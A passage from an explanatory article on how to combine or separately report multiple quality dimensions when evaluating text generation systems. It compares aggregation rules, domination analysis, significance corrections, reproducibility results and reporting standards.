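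The differences look much larger in their results for text generation. On nine datasets covering summarisation, translation, dialogue and image captions, they compared the mean with two versions of the Borda count. One version ranked the systems on each output, combined those rankings for each metric, and then combined the metrics. The other combined the rankings for all outputs and metrics at once. On eight of the nine datasets, a different system came first under each of the three methods.

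That figure warrants caution. The two Borda versions add up ranks from the same scores, so their results should usually be similar, but the correlations between them ranged from −0.08 to 0.28. Colombo and colleagues don't explain why. The scores also came mostly from automatic metrics, with some human ratings, so the results don't show what happens when researchers combine only human ratings.

One of their main arguments against the mean doesn't apply to ordinary human ratings either. Automatic metrics use different scales, some with no upper limit, so a metric with large numbers can dominate an average. This can't happen when raters score every dimension from 1 to 5, though dimensions whose scores vary more still have more influence.

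Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, studied a different step, combining one metric's scores over many outputs. They compared the mean with the median and with the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses for its votes. For two systems, this model counts how often each one scores higher on the same input. The data covered 296 evaluations of summarisation, translation, dialogue and image captioning with 18 automatic metrics. The mean and Bradley-Terry ordered only 9% of pairs of systems differently, but they produced different winners in 40% of the evaluations. The top systems often have close scores, so a few reversals can change the winner.

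Peyrard and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry because a few extreme scores can't distort it. They find it odd to call a system better when it does worse on most inputs. But extreme scores can be what a user cares about. Suppose one summariser scores 5 for consistency on nine articles out of ten and 1 on the tenth, while another scores 4.8 on all ten. Bradley-Terry ranks the first higher because it wins nine of the ten comparisons, although its mean is 4.6. A doctor should prefer the second, because the first badly misreports one article in ten. *AugAbEx* (2025), a study of legal summaries, adopted the Bradley-Terry comparison, though lawyers might well worry about rare serious errors too.

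*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often problems arise with majority comparison and the Borda count. It treats automatic measures of language models as voters, using a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, majority comparison on accuracy, speed and shortness of output put three models in a cycle. Adding one model to a field of 15 reversed the Borda order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

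Cycles were less common than these examples suggest. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subjects, models and measures, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The choice of measures made a large difference:

| Three measures used | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
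| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

The second row's consistent ranking offers limited reassurance because it counts accuracy twice and mostly ignores efficiency. The two accuracy measures differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one, so they nearly always agree and outvote the efficiency measure. In another collection of 80 datasets, only half gave a full ranking without contradictions.

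Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern when treating tasks as voters. In 18 benchmarks, the more the tasks differed from one another, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. If the dimensions of human evaluation behave the same way, combining them will be safest when they nearly agree, but in that case a single question would be enough.

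For human scores alone, one can apply the rules to the experts' ratings in SummEval. These are the ranks of seven of its systems, based on their average scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance:

| System | Mean | Borda count | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| LEAD-3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pegasus | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| NEUSUM | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Human reference | 5 | 5 | 5 |
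| GPT-2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Improve-abs | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Compared with ranking by mean score, the Borda count changes only the order of BART and LEAD-3, whose means differ by about 0.01. Ranking by lowest score changes the order more. It places GPT-2 above NEUSUM because NEUSUM's 3.22 for coherence is slightly below GPT-2's 3.30 for relevance, even though NEUSUM scores 4.98 for consistency and GPT-2 only 3.40. A minimum of 4.5 for consistency would keep NEUSUM and reject GPT-2, along with the human summaries, which score 4.47. For these systems, how a rule treats a serious weakness matters more than whether it uses scores or ranks, but seven systems from one dataset are too few to show how often that is true.

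### Matching the rule to the purpose

A threshold on consistency works best when a false statement makes a text unusable, as it does for a doctor who reads summaries without checking them. Preferably, the threshold limits the share of summaries that contain an unsupported statement. Strict lexicographic order is too strict even for this doctor, who would probably accept a drop of 0.01 in consistency to get summaries that make sense.

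An editor who corrects every text needs a weighted sum, with weights based on how long each kind of fault takes to fix.

Ranking systems by their lowest score on any dimension suits a product that people abandon over a single annoyance, such as a chatbot for casual conversation. The evaluation's designers first have to make the scales comparable, for instance by defining a 3 on every dimension as the point where users start to leave. Otherwise the rule may penalize a system for a harmless shortcoming because one scale is worded harshly. The geometric mean is a milder option for combining rates when a zero on one makes the other worthless, as with a chatbot that is always sensible but never specific.

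Rankings are most useful when the measures have no common unit and nobody can say how much of one is worth how much of another, as with ratings of coherence and seconds of waiting time. The Borda count then works reasonably well for a fixed list of systems, but badly for a public leaderboard, because each new entry can reorder the old ones. If majority comparison produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues advise taking the smallest group of systems that all beat everything outside it. In the example with X, Y and Z, that group contains all three, so a buyer still has to decide which dimension matters most, and would choose Y if they need reliable summaries.

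## Reporting dimensions separately and comparing systems without a single score

The right rule for ranking systems depends on what the texts are for, and the people who run an evaluation often don't know who will use the results. They can leave the choice to readers by publishing every system's score on every dimension. Each reader can then apply the rule that suits their purpose, and developers can see what needs work. Readers who want an average can calculate it from the separate scores, which they couldn't recover if only the average were published.

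### Domination

One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A reader who wants more of every quality can reject a dominated system without deciding how to weight the dimensions. For a feature dimension such as inquisitiveness, where too much is as bad as too little, researchers first have to convert the scores so that higher is always better.

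Removing dominated systems can shorten a list considerably. Of the seven SummEval systems ranked earlier under three rules, only BART, LEAD-3 and Pegasus are undominated. BART dominates GPT-2, Improve-abs and the human summaries, and LEAD-3 dominates NEUSUM, which ties with it on consistency and scores lower on every other dimension. Pegasus remains only because its relevance score is 0.02 points higher than BART's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

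None of the three invented summarisers dominates another. A leads on coherence, fluency and relevance, C leads on consistency, and B beats A on consistency and C on coherence. B therefore belongs on a list of undominated systems, although the mix of 40% A and 60% C showed that no set of non-negative weights can make it the sole winner.

### What each extra dimension costs

The more dimensions there are, the less often one system dominates another. Suppose two systems are equally likely to lead on each of d independent dimensions. Each system leads on all of them with probability (1/2)^d, so one dominates the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d). The last column of the table gives the average number of undominated systems when ten systems finish in random order on each dimension.

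| Dimensions | Chance that one of two systems dominates the other | Undominated systems out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 6.9 |

With four unrelated dimensions, a reader who relies on domination can reject only about three systems in ten. Real dimensions are usually related, so the reader can usually reject more. In the five WMT test sets that Shayegh and colleagues examined, accuracy and fluency gave the same order for about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With two dimensions, though not with four, researchers can also plot the systems on a chart, such as the accuracy-naturalness plane proposed for translation, and see the undominated ones along its upper edge.

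Adding a dimension can add systems to the undominated list but, ties aside, can't remove any. A developer whose summariser is worse than a rival's on all four usual dimensions could add a fifth on which it scores best, such as brevity, and truthfully report that no system dominates their summariser. Brevity may well matter to some readers, but the developer should have to explain why it matters for the summariser's intended use.

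### Comparing distributions instead of averages

Comparing average scores still assumes that the steps on a rating scale are equal. Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) compares systems without that assumption. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare programs that sort items into categories. Garces Arias and colleagues adapted a later version to generated text.

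Suppose that, on a single rating scale, every text from system X gets a 3, while half of system Y's texts get a 1 and half get a 5. Renumbering the scale can put either system ahead, so neither dominates the other. Now suppose half of system Z's texts get a 3 and half get a 5. At every point on the scale, Z's share of texts rated at or above that point is at least as large as X's or Y's. Z therefore dominates both, and it stays ahead under any renumbering that gives higher ratings higher numbers.

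A utility function turns a text's scores on several dimensions into one number for how good the text is. Garces Arias and colleagues consider every utility function that fits what the scores mean, rather than choosing one. To fit, a function must meet two requirements. The first is that if one text scores at least as high as another on every dimension, its utility must be at least as high.

The second requirement uses the extra information in interval scores. Suppose each text has an automatic score on an interval scale and a human rating on an ordinal one:

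| Improvement | Automatic score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| From text 1 to text 2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 2 to 5 |
| From text 3 to text 4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 to 4 |

The first improvement is larger on the automatic score (0.4 against 0.2), and its step from 2 to 5 on the human rating contains the second improvement's step from 3 to 4. Every permitted utility function therefore assigns the first improvement at least as large a gain as the second. If the second improvement had gone from 1 to 2 on the human rating, the functions could rank the two improvements differently, because nobody knows how a step from 1 to 2 compares with one from 2 to 5.

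System S dominates system T if

average utility of S's texts ≥ average utility of T's texts, for every permitted utility function

The systems that no other system strictly dominates form what Garces Arias and colleagues call the GSD-front.

This comparison can reveal differences that a table of averages hides. Suppose half of system M's summaries score 5 for both fluency and consistency and the other half score 1 for both, while half of system N's score 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency and the other half score the reverse. Both systems average 3 on both dimensions, but half of M's summaries are fully usable and none of N's are, so a reader who needs both qualities in the same summary should prefer M. The utility functions also include a text's lowest score, which can be a reason to keep B among the three summarisers. If every summary got its system's average scores, B would have the highest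 utility under that function.

Like ordinary domination, this method will leave many comparisons undecided, and the problem is worse here. To be ranked higher, a system must do at least as well as the other under every permitted function, including some that no reader would endorse, such as one that gives fluency nearly all the weight.

### The test on human and machine text

Garces Arias and colleagues also give a significance test for whether a system belongs to the front. For each rival, they calculate the system's smallest lead in average utility across all permitted utility functions, which is negative if any function puts the system behind. They then reshuffle the data many times to see what values chance would produce. The system passes only if its result is significant against every rival.

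To demonstrate the test, the researchers took 50 openings of Wikipedia and Wikinews articles. Each opening had one human continuation and five by the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, each written using a different method of choosing the next word. Two of the researchers rated all 300 continuations from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from, and an automatic measure called Q*Text provided a third score. The human text passed the test at the 5% level against all five methods, so the researchers concluded that none of them dominated it.

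This is a weak claim about human writing, because it means only that, for each automatic method, at least one permitted way of valuing the scores favours the human text. The result is also fragile. It holds if one of the 50 openings is unrepresentative of the rest, but not if two are.

The comparison also didn't test separate quality dimensions, because both human scores were ratings of overall quality. They came from two people who agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.52). The comparison avoided choosing weights between the two human scores and Q*Text, but Q*Text is itself a weighted combination of three measures: how predictable the text is, how little it repeats itself and how well it follows from the opening. Its developers had tuned those weights to match human ratings.

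Few researchers compare systems on several criteria jointly. Garces Arias and colleagues surveyed papers on text generation and found that the share reporting several metrics individually rose from 83.9% in 2022 to 88.0% in 2024, while the share comparing systems jointly fell from 10.2% to 7.6%. Use of statistical tests and confidence intervals also fell, from 32.6% of papers to 28.0%. Most readers therefore get a table of separate scores with no indication of which differences could be due to chance.

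### How separate scores can mislead

Reporting dimensions separately gives researchers several chances to find a favourable result. Suppose a new summariser is only as good as the old one, and they are compared on four unrelated dimensions. The new system will lead on at least one dimension 94% of the time (1 − 0.5^4). If the researchers wait for the results before deciding which dimension to emphasise, they can nearly always announce an improvement. A table of all four scores lets readers see the other three, but they still won't know about a fifth dimension that the researchers measured and left out.

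Testing each dimension separately for significance can still produce false differences between systems. At the usual 5% level, a test will show a difference between two equally good systems one time in 20. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5%. This chance is lower when the dimensions are correlated, and it falls to 5% if all four tests always give the same result. It grows with the number of systems. Five systems make ten pairs, so four dimensions require 40 tests. If all the systems are equally good, on average two of those tests will show a false difference.

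The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With four dimensions, a difference counts only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large between equally good systems) is 0.0125 or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 1/4 of 5%, the second with 2/4, and so on. They then accept every result up to the last one that falls within its limit. Yang and colleagues used this method to find which criteria are typical of each task. Here are both corrections with invented p-values:

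| Dimension | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Coherence | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Relevance | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| Fluency | 0.300 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |

Only the difference in consistency is significant under the Bonferroni correction, while the first three differences are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni limits the chance of accepting even one false difference, which suits a claim that will decide which product a hospital buys. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false differences among those accepted, which is usually enough for a developer looking for weaknesses to investigate.

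A claim that one system is better on all four dimensions needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because all four tests have to succeed, but it does need a lot of data. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the tests are independent, all four will succeed only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

Many evaluations are too small even for one dimension. Suppose the difference between two systems' scores on the same text has a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.2 points, researchers need about 196 texts, or 279 with the Bonferroni correction for four dimensions. The papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed used a median of 170 texts, and none used such a calculation to choose the number. Adding dimensions can further reduce the number of texts rated on each one. If raters score each dimension in a separate task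 to reduce the halo effect, a budget of 680 judgments covers 680 texts on one dimension but only 170 on four, which doubles the margin of error.

Even if a report leaves out the average, some readers will average the columns themselves or count how often each system comes first. The omission may also lead them to think that equal weights are a neutral choice. Researchers who know what the texts are for can help by stating which dimensions matter most.

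### What happens when another laboratory repeats an evaluation

A significance test covers the chance involved in sampling texts, and sometimes raters, but not everything that differs between two laboratories. In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeat published human evaluations as closely as they can, usually one quality dimension at a time. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight repeats of six evaluations:

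| What raters judged | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers for children | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether text rewritten in another style keeps its meaning | 6 of 15 |
| Factual truth of scientific definitions | 1 of 3 |

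Altogether, 29 of the 41 pairs kept their order. Of the 12 that didn't, nine came from the study of rewritten text, where the system with the highest original score, about 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat with 46. Only two people rated the scientific definitions each time. The original raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' output, while the new raters found them in 57%, 51% and 54%.

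Scores can change a lot when an evaluation is repeated, even if the ranking stays the same. The best machine system in the readability study averaged 4.71 out of 5 originally and 3.85 in the repeat, but it came second to the human-written questions both times. Readers therefore shouldn't compare one paper's 4.3 for coherence with another paper's 4.1, even if both used the same question. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an evaluation of how well three kinds of fact-checking explanation covered the important points, and the scores changed slightly but still supported the original conclusions.

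A dimension's name is a poor guide to whether repeating an evaluation will produce similar scores. Belz and colleagues measure the spread between original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. They consider a spread of up to about 10 good and one above about 30 poor. Across three studies of fluency with two repeats each, the spread ranged from 10 to 27. For informativeness, it was 7 in one study and 56 in another.

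The design of the evaluation seems to matter more. Results were usually more repeatable when evaluations had more raters or few possible answers. Comparisons between systems were also more repeatable than ratings of one output at a time, with an average spread of 16 compared with 23. These patterns come from only 26 sets of evaluations that differed in many ways, so we can't tell which design feature was responsible. But they give some reason to worry that the usual three raters are too few, and to prefer a well-run evaluation of two dimensions to a less thorough one of six.

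### What to report

Most of the work of reporting dimensions separately comes before anyone rates a text. On the *HEDS 3.0* form, researchers fill in a separate block for each quality dimension. They record the name, definition and exact question that raters will see, the closest standard name from a taxonomy such as QCET, the scale, and how they will turn the answers into scores. They also record how they will test for differences and how they will measure agreement between raters and between one rater's repeated judgments. Elsewhere on the form, they explain how they calculated the number of texts and link to any preregistration (a dated public plan for the study).

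Belz and Thomson, who created this version, recommend completing the form once the study design is final and changing it only for unforeseen events, such as losing a rater. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends the same for an earlier version, since researchers can answer most of its questions before the study begins. Such a plan is the best protection against choosing a flattering dimension after seeing the results. Researchers can also name one dimension in advance as the main one, test it at the full 5% level, and treat differences on the others as suggestions for further study.

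The form takes time, and few papers come close to this level of detail. Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details, and the median paper gave seven. Fewer than half reported how well the raters agreed. Such gaps make later work harder. The laboratory that repeated the study of rewritten text had to estimate the scores by measuring the bars in a chart, because the original paper didn't print them.

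A table of averages should also give a margin of error for each average and a count of how many texts received each rating. When a text has to be good in several ways at once, researchers should also report the share of texts that reach a minimum rating on every dimension, which would distinguish system M from system N.

The questions on the HEDS form cover one dimension at a time, so researchers have to report the correlations between dimensions separately. Correlations across systems help readers judge how much changing the weights could alter the ranking. Correlations across texts, preferably between different raters' scores, help readers judge whether two questions measured the same thing. Publishing the individual ratings lets readers check both kinds of correlation.

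Finally, researchers can report the range of weights over which each system wins. To set this up, they can follow *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), which describes each system by its average result on every criterion and defines a "weight family", the set of weightings that users may apply when they compare systems. Researchers then need to agree only on which weightings are reasonable, rather than on a single one.

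For the three summarisers, the earlier threshold of 2/7 for consistency applies only if the other dimensions share the remaining weight equally. Without that condition, the result is:

| Weight on consistency | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 6.25% | A, however the rest is divided |
| 6.25% to 40% | A or C, depending on how the rest is divided |
| Above 40% | C, however the rest is divided |

The limits come from the most extreme ways of dividing the remaining weight. Let w be the weight on consistency, where C leads A by 1.5 points. A's largest lead over C is 1 point, on coherence, so if coherence gets all the remaining weight, C wins when 1.5w > 1 − w, or w > 0.4. A's smallest lead is 0.1 points, on fluency, so if fluency gets all the remaining weight, A wins when 0.1(1 − w) > 1.5w, or w < 0.0625.

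A hospital whose doctors all want at least half the weight on consistency can therefore choose C without settling how much coherence or relevance should count. News editors who want between 20% and 35% of the weight on consistency still have to decide which system to choose, and they can use the table to see what to discuss.

If every possible set of weights were equally likely, A would win 62% of the time and C 38%. This summary of the range doesn't give A a 62% chance of being the right choice, because it includes weightings that almost nobody would want, such as putting 90% of the weight on fluency.

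The limits are also only as precise as the scores. If A's true consistency were 3.6 instead of 3.4, C would be certain to beat A only if consistency had more than 43% of the weight, rather than 40%. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the rated texts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the limits for each sample. If the upper limit falls between 35% and 45% in nearly all the samples, the hospital's choice is safe. A reader who puts 42% of the weight on consistency would need more ratings to tell which system is better, or could reasonably pick either.
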